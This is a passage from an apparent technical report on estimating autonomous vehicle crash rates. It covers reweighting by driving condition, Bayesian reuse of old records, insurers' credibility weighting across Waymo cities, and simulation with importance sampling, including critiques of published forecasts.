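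A wrong answer from a remote agent can cause a crash. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had said that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. An assessor can't assume that this safeguard always works, though one case doesn't show how often it fails.

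The crashes that wrong answers add per million miles are

requests per million miles × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers the car follows × share of those that end in a crash

Suppose a car asks for help every 10 miles, agents get one answer in 10,000 wrong, the car follows half of the wrong answers, and one in 50 of the wrong answers it follows leads to a crash. Wrong answers then add 0.1 crashes per million miles. If an emergency makes requests ten times as frequent, wrong answers add 1 crash per million miles, or 2 if hurried agents make twice as many mistakes. The companies have published none of these four quantities, so outsiders can't do this calculation for a real fleet.

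A company can reduce delays by letting its cars proceed without asking a remote agent, as Waymo now does in some outages. This makes the service safer if agents approved nearly every request, because the confirmations were then mostly wasted time. If agents sometimes stopped a car from pulling out in front of someone, though, the change leaves fewer cars stranded but causes some crashes. Waymo could find out which is true by replaying the logged requests that agents refused.

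## Extending the estimate to conditions with little or no driving record

A machine-alone crash rate describes the conditions in which the car drove, whether it comes from driverless miles or from replays of supervised ones. Reweighting is the simplest way to adjust the rate for the target conditions, and it works well if the car has driven enough in each of them. Where it hasn't, the assessor has to use evidence from other conditions or cities, and the estimate then depends on how similar those are to the target.

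### Reweighting and its margin of error

An assessor reweights a record by multiplying the crash rate in each condition by that condition's share of the target miles and adding the results, as in the earlier weighted sum. Suppose a car has driven 10 million miles without a supervisor in the two conditions of the earlier worked example. It had 20 crashes in 9.9 million ordinary miles (2.02 per million miles) and 30 crashes in 100,000 miles of heavy rain at night (300 per million miles). If heavy rain at night makes up 10% of the target miles, the estimate is 0.90 × 2.02 + 0.10 × 300, or 31.8 crashes per million miles.

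An approximate 95% margin for chance is

2 × √(*w*₁²*k*₁/*n*₁² + *w*₂²*k*₂/*n*₂² + …)

where *w* is a condition's share of the target miles, *k* is the number of crashes in it and *n* is the distance driven in it, in millions of miles. Here the margin is 11, so the rate is roughly 21 to 43. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the rare condition. Another 9.9 million ordinary miles would leave the margin at 11, while another 100,000 miles in heavy rain at night would reduce it to about 8.

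Reweighting assumes that the crash rate within each condition is the same in both places. Heavy rain at night may be harder for the car on a flooded street in Miami than on a wide, well-drained road in Phoenix. Splitting the condition by road type would help but leave fewer miles in each part.

### Conditions with few miles or none

If there are no crashes in the rare condition, the formula wrongly gives that condition no margin, so the 3/*n* rule is better. Zero crashes in 10,000 miles (0.01 million) are compatible with a rate of up to 3 ÷ 0.01, or 300 crashes per million miles. If the condition makes up 10% of the target miles, it could add 30 crashes per million miles to the overall rate, however good the car's record is elsewhere.

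To show that the rare condition adds less than 1 crash per million miles, the company would have to lower its upper limit on the crash rate in that condition to 10 per million miles. That takes 300,000 miles in the condition without a crash. If only 1% of the fleet's driving is in heavy rain at night, the fleet has to drive 30 million miles in total to get those 300,000 miles.

If a car has driven no miles in a condition, *n* is zero and the data give no upper limit on its crash rate there. Waymo's cars have hardly driven in snow, for example, so an assessor estimating the risk in a snowy city has to assume how often they would crash in snow. Suppose the car has 2 crashes per million ordinary miles, and snow makes up 10% of the target miles. If the assessor assumes that the car crashes at most 20 times as often in snow, snow adds at most 4 crashes per million target miles. If the assumed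 factor is 200, snow adds at most 40. The driving record gives no reason to prefer either factor, so the assessor should publish the assumption and the reason for it alongside the estimate.

Human crash rates are available for places where no self-driving car has been, so they can be used to extrapolate a self-driving system's crash rate to those places. The result can depend heavily on which city the calculation starts from, as Waymo's record in Atlanta shows. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.44 injury crashes per million miles, 3.3 times the human rate in Phoenix. If Waymo's own rate rose in the same proportion from Phoenix to Atlanta, it would be 1.85 per million miles, or 16 injury crashes over the 8.6 million miles its cars had driven in Atlanta by June 2026. The same calculation starting from San Francisco gives between five and six, and the cars actually had about seven.

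If the true expectation were 16 crashes, the chance of seven or fewer would be only about 1%, so the Phoenix forecast was probably wrong. The average of Waymo's four older cities, 0.67 crashes per million miles, gives a forecast of about six crashes without using any human data. This forecast did well in Atlanta, but one city is a weak test, and Atlanta has little snow.

### What treating all miles alike conceals

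Many assessments use only total miles and total crashes. Popov (2025) calls this a black-box assessment in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*. The paper proposes separately estimating the crash rate in each condition and the share of driving in each condition, each with its own uncertainty, and then combining them.

In his main example, an assessor starts with beliefs about five invented conditions. Five cars then drive a total of 500 miles without a crash, and the assessor updates the estimates of both the crash rates and the shares.

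| Condition | Crash-free miles | Crashes per 1,000 miles, before | After | Share of miles, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 10% | 23% |
| 2 | 123 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 10% | 22% |
| 3 | 109 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 76 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 30% | 18% |
| 5 | 65 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 10% | 12% |

After 500 miles without a crash, the expected crash rate falls in every condition. But the overall rate, the weighted sum of these rates, rises from 2.29 to 2.45 crashes per 1,000 miles. The cars drove in the most dangerous condition far more than the assessor had expected, so its share more than doubles. If the shares had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen to 1.95.

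A black-box assessment does not account for this shift. Before the test, the assessor is 41% confident that the true rate is at most 2 crashes per 1,000 miles. Popov finds that the 500 test miles raise this confidence to 56% in a black-box assessment but lower it to 36% when the assessor keeps the conditions separate. Even Conservative Bayesian Inference gives 54%, because it is conservative about a single overall rate and not about a change in the mix of conditions.

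The 500 crash-free miles should raise the risk estimate only if they are representative of future driving. Popov's calculation assumes they are, which is reasonable if the cars were carrying ordinary passengers. If engineers deliberately sent the cars to difficult roads, the test mix doesn't indicate the target mix, and the correct figure is the lower one, 1.95. An assessor should normally take the target shares from weather records, traffic counts and demand forecasts, and use the test log only for the crash rates.

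Popov's method also assumes that an assessor learns nothing about one condition from driving in another. This is too strict, because a fault in detecting pedestrians could cause crashes in both sunshine and rain. Popov shows that a black-box assessment, at the opposite extreme, is equivalent to counting every mile as if the car had driven it in all the conditions at once, so a mile on an empty motorway counts as a mile in a crowded city centre. A mile in one condition presumably provides some evidence about the others, but less than a mile driven in them would. Popov suggests modelling the connection between conditions, but leaves how to estimate it to later work.

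His conditions and crash rates are invented, and the rates are hundreds of times higher than Waymo's, so the example proves that a black-box assessment can be too optimistic, not that it usually is. Even when the two methods agree, keeping the conditions separate helps when the company moves to a new city, because it can keep the rates it already knows and test only the conditions that need more evidence.

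### Reusing a record when the new conditions look no worse

Sometimes an assessor has good reason to think that the new conditions are no harder than the old ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) points out that assessors in this position tend either to count the old driving record in full or to discard it. The paper extends Conservative Bayesian Inference so that the old record can count in part.

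Their example is a car that drives in one city through autumn and winter, then through spring and summer, with the same software. They count traffic scenarios instead of miles, and the assessor states three beliefs:

- With 80% confidence, the car fails in at most one in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- With 80% confidence, it fails in at most one in 10,000 summer scenarios.
- With 90% confidence, its failure probability in summer is no higher than in winter.

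The claim to test is that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios, which is weaker than the second belief. As before, the method gives the lowest confidence in this claim that is consistent with the stated beliefs.

With no winter record, the researchers calculate 84.4% confidence in the claim after 200 summer scenarios without a failure. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises that confidence to 89.9%. They estimate that 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old conditions can replace about 120 in the new ones.

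The 90% figure comes from judgement. In the example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which supports the belief that summer is no worse than winter. But summer could have fewer difficult scenarios and still be more dangerous if those scenarios, such as children running into the road during the school holidays, were harder for the car. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to tie the figure to a measure of how well one set of scenarios represents another.

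### Why the benefit runs out

A simplified version with only four possibilities shows why more winter driving eventually stops helping. These probabilities fit all three beliefs:

| | Safe in summer | Dangerous in summer |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe in winter** | 70% | 10% |
| **Dangerous in winter** | 10% | 10% |

A long enough winter record without a failure rules out the bottom row. That leaves two possibilities, initially given 70% and 10%, so the assessor's confidence that the car is safe in summer rises from 80% to 87.5%. Raising it further requires summer driving, because a car that is safe in winter but dangerous in summer would have the same perfect winter record.

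The published percentages appear too high. With no winter record, the calculation should reduce to the basic method that Zhao and colleagues used. The odds start at 4 to 1 and grow to 4 × e^(0.0009 × 200), or about 4.8 to 1, after 200 summer scenarios. This gives a confidence of 82.7%, rather than the published 84.4%.

The figure of 89.9% has a similar problem. Suppose "safe" in the table means exactly one failure in 10,000 scenarios and "dangerous" means just over one in 1,000. After 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, the confidence is then 86.3%. These probabilities fit the three beliefs, so the lowest possible confidence is at most 86.3%. The paper omits its proof, so the reason for the difference is unclear. An assessor should recalculate the figures before using them, and treat the exchange of 1,000 old scenarios for 120 new ones as a rough guide.

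The method doesn't justify moving a car to harsher conditions. To use it for a move from summer to winter, the assessor would have to believe that winter is no worse, although winter has more of the difficult scenarios. The old driving record quickly becomes less useful as confidence in that belief falls. Suppose the assessor starts with a 20% doubt that the car is safe in the new conditions, and is only 80% confident that they are no worse. All of that doubt could then come from the possibility that the car is safe in the old conditions but dangerous in the new ones, and a longer record in the old conditions can't reduce it.

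### When the software changes too

The Warwick calculation also assumes the car stays the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work that reuses evidence from before a change to the vehicle, assuming the change is an improvement. A company entering a new city may change both the conditions and the software, which makes the old record harder to use.

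In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy, the part of the software that chooses the car's movements, on human driving in Boston. On simulated Singapore streets, where traffic keeps to the left, the policy reached its goal in only 42% of the nine-second scenarios. They then trained copies of the policy together in a simulator built from Singapore's map, speed limits and traffic density, which raised the success rate to over 90%.

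The experiment used a research policy, not a commercial system, and missing a goal isn't the same as crashing. Moving to another continent is also an unusually hard test. But the experiment shows that good driving in one city doesn't guarantee good driving in another. The improved policy behaves differently from the original, so a crash record from Boston would no longer describe the software driving in Singapore.

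### How insurers combine a city's record with the average

A company that already operates in several cities can use their records to estimate the crash rate in the next one, but it needs to decide how far to trust a short record from a single city. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) presented Austin as the city that "bucked the trend", based on two crashes there in the IIHS study. By June 2026, after 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles there, the lowest rate of its five cities. The two studies count different kinds of crash, and the software had changed, but the early Austin figure was a poor guide to the later rate.

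Insurers face this problem whenever they price a small group of customers. They use credibility theory, which combines the group's own record with the average for all groups:

blended rate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × overall rate

The credibility weight *Z* is between 0 and 1. In the standard version, known as Bühlmann–Straub,

*Z* = *n* / (*n* + *K*)

where *n* is the group's exposure, here the miles driven in a city. *K* is large if rates vary mainly by chance and small if there are real differences between the groups. A city's own record therefore counts for more if it is long, or if cities really do differ.

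In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) applied this to 648 crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026. He estimated that the cars drove 116 million miles in the four cities over that period, which gives an overall rate of 5.59 crashes per million miles.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Own rate | Credibility weight | Blended rate |
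|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin's blended rate is 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or about 6.1. Austin's own rate is the highest of the four, but its short record gets so little weight that the blended rate is almost the same as those of San Francisco and Los Angeles.

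The weights imply that *K* is about 56 million miles. A city would need that much driving before its own record counted for half of the estimate, and about 500 million miles before it counted for 90%.

These crashes include very minor contacts and are counted regardless of who was at fault. An insurer pays only for successful claims, and Jang notes that an earlier study of Waymo found about 0.43 liability claims per million miles, less than a tenth of the crash rate here. An insurer could use the same method but would need to apply it to claims instead of crashes.

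### A problem with the mileage

The differences between the cities in Jang's table are probably exaggerated. He had no mileage by city for the period, so he divided the total according to each city's share of all Waymo's miles up to December 2025. This assigns too many miles to Phoenix, where Waymo has operated longest, and too few to cities where it has recently grown.

The error is clearest in Austin. Waymo had driven 3.22 million miles there by June 2025, according to the trade site EVMagz, and 10.72 million by December, according to Waymo. That is 7.5 million miles in six months, more than the 7.29 million that Jang allows for the whole period.

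A better estimate uses Waymo's mileage totals for each city in June 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. If Waymo's cars drove the same distance each month in the first half of 2026, they drove about 14 million miles in Austin between July 2025 and April 2026. Austin's crash rate is then about 5 per million miles, half of Jang's figure. The same method gives about 3.5 for Phoenix, 4.5 for Los Angeles and 5.9 for San Francisco.

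These estimates are also approximate, because Waymo's mileage grew during 2026 and a few of the crashes happened in June 2025. But the rates now range from 3.5 to 5.9 instead of 2.9 to 10.2. With smaller differences between cities, *K* would be larger, and each city's own record would get less weight than in Jang's table.

### Does it help to know which cities are alike?

The standard formula pulls every city towards the same average. Jang wanted a forecast for Boston to depend more on San Francisco than on Phoenix, because Boston's streets are more like San Francisco's. He divided seven cities into 5,239 hexagons, each about 460 metres across, and collected public data on their roads, junctions, traffic signals, population, land use and past crashes. He then trained a small neural network to place hexagons with similar human-driver crash rates close together.

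Averaging each city's hexagons gives the city a position, and the distance between two cities' positions determines their similarity score, which is 1 for identical cities. Boston and San Francisco score 0.87, and Austin and Phoenix score 0.91. In Jang's full model, which also accounts for weather, night driving and software version, when two cities have a high score, each city's crash rate has more influence on the forecast for the other.

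Jang tested the idea by leaving out one city at a time and forecasting its crashes from the other three. He scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual number of crashes, so a score closer to zero is better. The score was −133 for a model with a single rate for all cities, −28 for a model that let cities differ but ignored their similarity, and −30 for the model with learned similarity.

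Pooling the cities while allowing for differences is therefore much better than assuming one common rate. Much of the improvement probably comes from accounting for uncertainty. The common-rate model left little room for Phoenix to differ from the other cities, and it did very badly there. The small gap between the other two models is weak evidence that either is better, because their order changed when Jang repeated the calculation.

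Four cities are too few to show whether learned similarity helps. Jang simulated cities whose crash rates followed his similarity scores, with 40 claims in each. He needed about 12 cities for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage over a simpler measure of similarity. More than 12 may be needed in practice, because the simulation assumes that the scores are correct. More driving in the same four cities would help little, because each city provides only one example of how a city can differ from the average.

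There are reasons to doubt that they are. The network learned from human crashes, and Jang acknowledges that it may miss hazards particular to self-driving cars, such as construction zones or emergency vehicles. The weather data in his model cover rain and fog but not snow. An assessor can't learn from driving in San Francisco how the car would handle a Boston winter, even if the two cities look similar on a street map.

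### The forecasts for Boston, Miami and Denver

Jang used the model to forecast crash rates in three cities before any local driving. The last column of this table, which is not Jang's, shows the effect of correcting an apparent error in the forecasts.

| City | Most similar Waymo city | Published forecast, crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | San Francisco (0.87) | 1.18 (0.14–8.28) | 7.2 |
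| Denver | Austin (0.76) | 0.98 (0.20–3.94) | 6.0 |
| Miami | San Francisco (0.80) | 0.68 (0.05–11.35) | 4.2 |

All three published forecasts are well below 2.90, the lowest rate among the four cities they are based on. The Boston forecast is a sixth of the rate in San Francisco, the city Boston is supposed to resemble. There could be a good reason for forecasts this low, such as much easier roads, but Jang doesn't give one.

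The likely explanation is that Jang's formula for a new city, given in an appendix, omits the effect of the software version. His model adds up the logarithms of several effects: a baseline, the local conditions, the city and the software version. The formula includes only the first three. One version accounts for about 99% of the crashes, and its average effect is 1.81 on the log scale, so leaving it out divides the forecast by e^1.81, or about 6.1.

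The last column shows the published forecasts multiplied by 6.1. All three corrected figures fall within the range of the four observed cities, and Boston's is close to San Francisco's 6.98, as expected from the similarity score. The correction is only approximate, because it applies an average effect to a median forecast. Jang would have to run the model again to correct the intervals, because errors in the baseline and in the version effect partly cancel out, so multiplying the intervals by 6.1 wouldn't work.

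Leaving out the software version could be defensible if the forecast were for future software that nobody has observed yet, but the interval would then have to include the uncertainty about that software, which the published formula doesn't add. A company entering Boston would also be more likely to start with the software it already uses elsewhere.

The version effect is doubtful because it implies that the dominant version crashes about 14 times as often as the one before it. The public mileage isn't broken down by version, so the gap may reflect how the model divides the miles rather than how well each version drives. This doubt doesn't make the published forecasts any more reliable, because the model can't reproduce the crash rates in the four cities without the effect, whatever it measures.

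An insurer that set its Boston premium from the uncorrected forecast of 1.18 crashes per million miles would charge about a sixth of what the corrected forecast of 7.2 implies. It might also see seven crashes in the first million miles as a dangerous failure, although the corrected forecast is for about that many. Jang describes one crash in that distance as roughly what the model expects, but if the true rate were 7.2, the chance of one crash or none would be below 1%.

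For a new city without snow, the average of the four existing cities, about 5 crashes per million miles, is a better starting point than any published forecast. The margin around it should be at least wide enough to cover the differences between those cities. For Boston or Denver in winter, the insurer would still need a separate assumption about snow.

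## Using simulation and track tests for rare conditions

A company whose cars have never driven in snow, or have encountered only a few dangerous cut-ins, can simulate these conditions or recreate them on a test track. It can then estimate the crash rate instead of guessing. But the estimate depends on how often the conditions occur on real roads and how closely the tests resemble them, and an assessor needs real driving data to check both.

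### From scenarios to a crash rate

In scenario-based testing, a company puts its system through chosen situations instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. A United Nations working party is building its method for assessing automated vehicles around such tests. The method combines simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*). The working party leaves others to supply the practical tools.

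Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise one way to turn the results into a rate:

1. Identify the scenarios that can occur in the operating envelope, such as another car cutting in.
2. Estimate how often each scenario occurs, and how often its details take each value.
3. Simulate the system's response.
4. Multiply the share of runs that end in a crash by the scenario's real frequency, and add up the results for all scenarios.

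To get expected harm instead of a crash rate, Op den Camp and de Gelder also multiply by the consequences of each crash.

The details in the second step can be simple. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, University of Michigan, October 2026) describes a cut-in by two numbers, the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move across. The team used 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic to find realistic values.

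Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens 10 times per million miles, and 20 of 10,000 simulated cut-ins end in a crash. Dangerous cut-ins then add

10 × 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.02 crashes per million miles

A fleet would have to drive a billion miles, nearly four times Waymo's driverless total, to encounter 10,000 dangerous cut-ins. Engineers can simulate that many and rerun them for every software release.

The crash estimate depends as much on how often the condition occurs on real roads as on the simulation. If dangerous cut-ins actually happen 100 times per million miles rather than 10, they add 0.2 crashes per million miles instead of 0.02, and the company can't find that mistake by running more simulations. A rate based on a correct count can still be imprecise. If the company counted 10 cut-ins in a million miles, the 95% confidence interval is 4.8 to 18.4 per million miles.

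Betschinske and colleagues describe a cautious way to combine the two uncertainties. The assessor finds an upper limit for each factor with 97.5% confidence, then multiplies the limits. Here, multiplying 18.4 cut-ins per million miles by 0.31 crashes per 100 cut-ins gives a combined limit of 0.057 crashes per million miles. Each factor's limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the assessor can have at least 95% confidence in the combined limit. Ten times as much simulation would reduce the combined limit to about 0.042, while counting cut-ins over 100 million miles would reduce it to 0.033.

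### Simulating dangerous cases more often

The car in this example handles 99.8% of dangerous cut-ins, so most simulated runs reveal little. With importance sampling, the tester simulates the worst cases more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference.

Let *P*(*x*) be the real probability of a case *x*, such as a particular gap and speed difference, and let *c*(*x*) be 1 if the car crashes in that case and 0 if it doesn't. The overall crash probability is the sum over all cases:

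Σ *P*(*x*) × *c*(*x*)

Suppose the simulator instead picks case *x* with probability *q*(*x*). Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ *q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *c*(*x*)

This is the average result over the simulated cases, with each result weighted by *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), the real frequency divided by the simulated frequency.

For example, suppose 1% of dangerous cut-ins leave a very short gap, and the simulator raises that share to 50%, or 5,000 out of 10,000 runs.

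| Type of cut-in | Real share | Simulated share | Weight | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short gap | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 900 | 18 |
| Other | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 1 | 1.98 |

The weighted total is about 20 crashes in 10,000 cut-ins, the same as before. Without the weights, the estimated crash probability would be 9%, 45 times too high.

The margin for chance is now about 21%, compared with 45% when the simulator used the real proportions. Nearly all of the remaining margin comes from the one crash in the second row. If the simulator had used only 1% of its runs for those other cut-ins, a single crash among them would have had a weight of 99, more than five times the weight of all the short-gap crashes together. If it had never simulated them, no weighting could have accounted for their crashes. Importance sampling therefore works best when testers already know which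 cases are dangerous, and is less reliable for a system that fails in cases that look easy.

Researchers have applied the method to automated vehicles for at least a decade. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) used driving data from the University of Michigan to simulate unsafe cut-ins, and reported that this made testing about 2,000 to 20,000 times faster. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) did the same for following another car. Each paper covered a single manoeuvre. Later work extended importance sampling to whole streets full of traffic, which is how the 2026 Michigan assessment uses it.

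### The 2026 Michigan assessment

The assessment has two tests. The first resembles a human driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a cut-in or turning left across traffic. Liu and colleagues sort the cases for each skill by difficulty. For instance, a high-risk cut-in requires harder braking than people used in about 99% of recorded cut-ins. They leave out trivial cases and those in which nobody could avoid a crash. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides in any attempt.

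In the second test, the car drives laps of a simulated street network with traffic lights and roundabouts. The other vehicles mostly behave normally. At critical moments, the simulator picks the vehicle that poses the greatest danger and makes its dangerous moves more likely. Each altered move gets a weight, which is its real probability divided by its simulated probability, and the simulator multiplies the weights for all the altered moves in a lap. If it made two moves each 100 times more likely than they really are, a crash on that lap counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash.

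*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of both tests on Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS. Autoware passed only 6 of the 14 skills. Over about 3,500 laps, its estimated crash rate was 3,010 per million miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate of 3.

In the skills test, the system collided in 79% of the cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and in none where the pedestrian used one. The 79% isn't an estimate of how often the system would hit pedestrians on the road, because the testers chose many hard cases and, unlike in the lap test, didn't weight the results by how often each case really occurs.

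The laps also revealed faults that the testers hadn't looked for. In one small roundabout, the car planned a new path around a vehicle edging in, then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions relative to each other. The Autoware developers fixed the fault after the team reported it. At a junction, the car stopped on a green light for a vehicle facing a red one, because its prediction software didn't account for traffic lights.

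The trial is good evidence that the method can find faults, but weaker evidence that it can measure the risk of a good system. A car that crashes every 332 miles will crash often in ordinary simulation too, so this was an easy case for importance sampling. The moves made more common in the simulator are also selected using an estimate of how well a human driver would cope with them, so the method may miss moves that are easy for a person but difficult for the software. As in the cut-in example, a few crashes in such cases could dominate the estimate.

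The trial covered daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, on roads with a 30 mph limit. The researchers gave the software the true positions of other road users, bypassing its perception system. The crash rate therefore excludes crashes caused by failing to detect something and can't be used to estimate the risk in rain or darkness.

### When to stop testing, and what a pass proves

A car that passes all 36 cut-in cases in the skills test has been tested on only 36 combinations of gap and speed. If these were chosen at random, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 8% in such cases. Liu and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by assuming that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. But Betschinske and colleagues cite research showing that a system's behaviour doesn't always change smoothly from one case to the next. The roundabout fault, which depended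 on small differences in position, is another reason to doubt that assumption.

Some of the researchers behind Conservative Bayesian Inference have criticised scenario testing more generally. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out that a company can test every scenario type on its list without knowing how much risk remains. They propose measuring the probability of failure in a randomly selected scenario, which is the same weighted sum as the overall crash rate, with each scenario type weighted by its share of real driving. Testers can stop once they are confident enough that this probability is below an acceptable level. They can't apply this rule with only a list of passes, because the list doesn't include the shares.

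The shares also determine whether scenario testing finds faults faster than ordinary driving. Suppose there are 100 types of scenario, and a fault in one type causes a failure in 1% of cases. A company that runs 10,000 tests, spread evenly over the types, has a 63% chance of finding the fault. If that type makes up only 0.1% of real driving, 10,000 scenarios drawn at random from real driving would include about 10 of it, and the chance of finding the fault would be about 10%. If it makes up 10% of real driving, random selection would almost certainly find the fault, so scenario testing would be the worse choice.

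Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. A testing team could fix many such faults without reducing the risk much.

### Can these methods replace road driving?

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to validate a system's remaining risk with less driving, including simulation and scenario testing. They concluded that none could fully replace road tests. They acknowledge that their ratings of the methods are subjective. But the conclusion is unlikely to reflect the interests of their funder, Continental, a car-parts supplier that would benefit from shorter road tests.

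One approach in the review estimates the collision rate from near misses. A company records how close its cars come to a collision, fits a curve to the most extreme values and extends the curve to the point of contact. Earlier studies obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics from much less driving than a direct count would need. But the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness, and an assessor who tries several measures could end up choosing the one that makes the cars look safest.

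A company can also run new software on old recordings. This works reasonably well until the company changes the hardware. A camera with a different resolution or mounting position would have recorded different images, and the reviewers found no published method for showing that old recordings are still valid.

### Checking a simulator against the road

A simulator hides real failures if its conditions are easier than those on the road, and produces unrealistic ones if they are harder. Even with realistic images, it can give the wrong crash rate. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that tried to measure or reduce the differences between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception and 96 compared driving behaviour, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions.

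Testers can check simulated sensor data by running the same perception software on real recordings and on simulated copies of the same scenes. If the software detects a pedestrian at 60 metres in a real downpour but at 90 metres in the simulated one, the simulated rain is too easy. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), which is about simulated rain, warns that a test condition isn't credible just because testers can control and repeat it. They also have to validate it against real data.

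The same paper cites a demanding standard for simulating other road users. Their speeds, following distances and yielding should match those of real traffic, and so should their near misses and the rate, type and severity of their crashes. Matching ordinary driving isn't enough, because simulated drivers could keep realistic distances for thousands of miles and then react to an emergency far better than real drivers would.

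The researchers tuned the Michigan simulator to match real crash statistics. They made simulated human drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, then adjusted how often each kind of error occurred until the frequencies of different crash types matched the real ones. The simulated drivers have 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, which shows that the tuning worked. A better test of the simulator would be to predict the crash rate in another city before looking at its records.

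Zhao and colleagues suggest testing a simulator by comparing a system's failure rates in simulation and on the road. In their invented example, 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) include a near miss, compared with 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator passes if there is at least 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other. The confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails. After the testers improve it, 58 of 2,000 simulated scenarios (2.9%) include a near miss, and it just passes.

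The testers then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with an interval from 2.7% to 3.0%. That narrow interval applies only to the simulator. With the permitted error of two percentage points, the road rate could be from about 0.8% to 4.8%. Even this range assumes that the 500 road scenarios were representative.

This check doesn't work directly on crashes, because 500 road scenarios will usually include none, and an inaccurate simulator that also produced none would appear to agree perfectly. Near misses are more useful, particularly in rare conditions. In the earlier worked example, we would expect a car to have three crashes in 10,000 miles of driving in heavy rain at night. If it has 100 near misses for every crash, it would have about 300 over that distance, enough to estimate the near-miss rate to within about 12%. A simulator that gets this rate badly wrong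 is unlikely to be right about crashes, although one that gets it right could still be wrong about the share of near misses that become crashes.

### Whether the scenarios represent real driving

Even a perfect simulator gives a misleading crash rate if the scenarios are unrepresentative. An assessor has to check that the scenarios cover all the important types and appear at realistic frequencies.

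The Michigan skills test covers types of crash that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. A car could pass all 14 skills without being tested on the types that made up the other 36.7%. The county's figures also reflect how human drivers crash, and a self-driving car may crash in different ways.

Researchers have proposed several measures of how completely a set of scenarios covers an operating envelope, but Betschinske and colleagues found no agreement on how much coverage is enough. Some methods estimate the chance that a scenario type is still missing from the data, much as the Good–Turing estimate does. Op den Camp and de Gelder report that one European research project has linked scenario databases from different organisations, and another is developing measures of coverage and representativeness for the combined data. The combined data should help with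 conditions that are rare in one country and common in another.

An assessor can compare the frequencies of real and simulated crash types using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Suppose real crashes are 50% rear-end, 30% crossing and 20% pedestrian, while simulated ones are 40%, 30% and 30%. The distance is (10 + 0 + 10) ÷ 2, or 10 percentage points, so a tenth of the simulated crashes would have to change type to match the real mix.

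*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses this measure to assess CrashSim, a program that generates crash scenarios. CrashSim's mix of 16 crash types was much closer to the real mix than those of two competing programs, but the comparison favours CrashSim because the real mix was one of its inputs. The measure also ignores the overall crash rate, so a simulator with ten times too many crashes of every type would have a distance of zero.

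### What simulation can and can't reach

The best argument for simulation is that some evidence is impossible or unethical to collect any other way. For example, a company can simulate a car approaching thousands of children overnight and measure how often it stops in time, a test it could never run with real children.

A simulator contains only the conditions that somebody built into it or that a model learned from data. It can still reveal unexpected faults by combining familiar elements in new ways, as the roundabout fault shows. But the Michigan simulator could not have revealed a fault in detecting pedestrians through heavy rain, because it simulated neither rain nor sensors. Models that learn from recorded traffic can produce realistic variations on the recordings, but if those contain no snow, an assessor has no good reason to trust the models' version of a blizzard.

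### What track tests add

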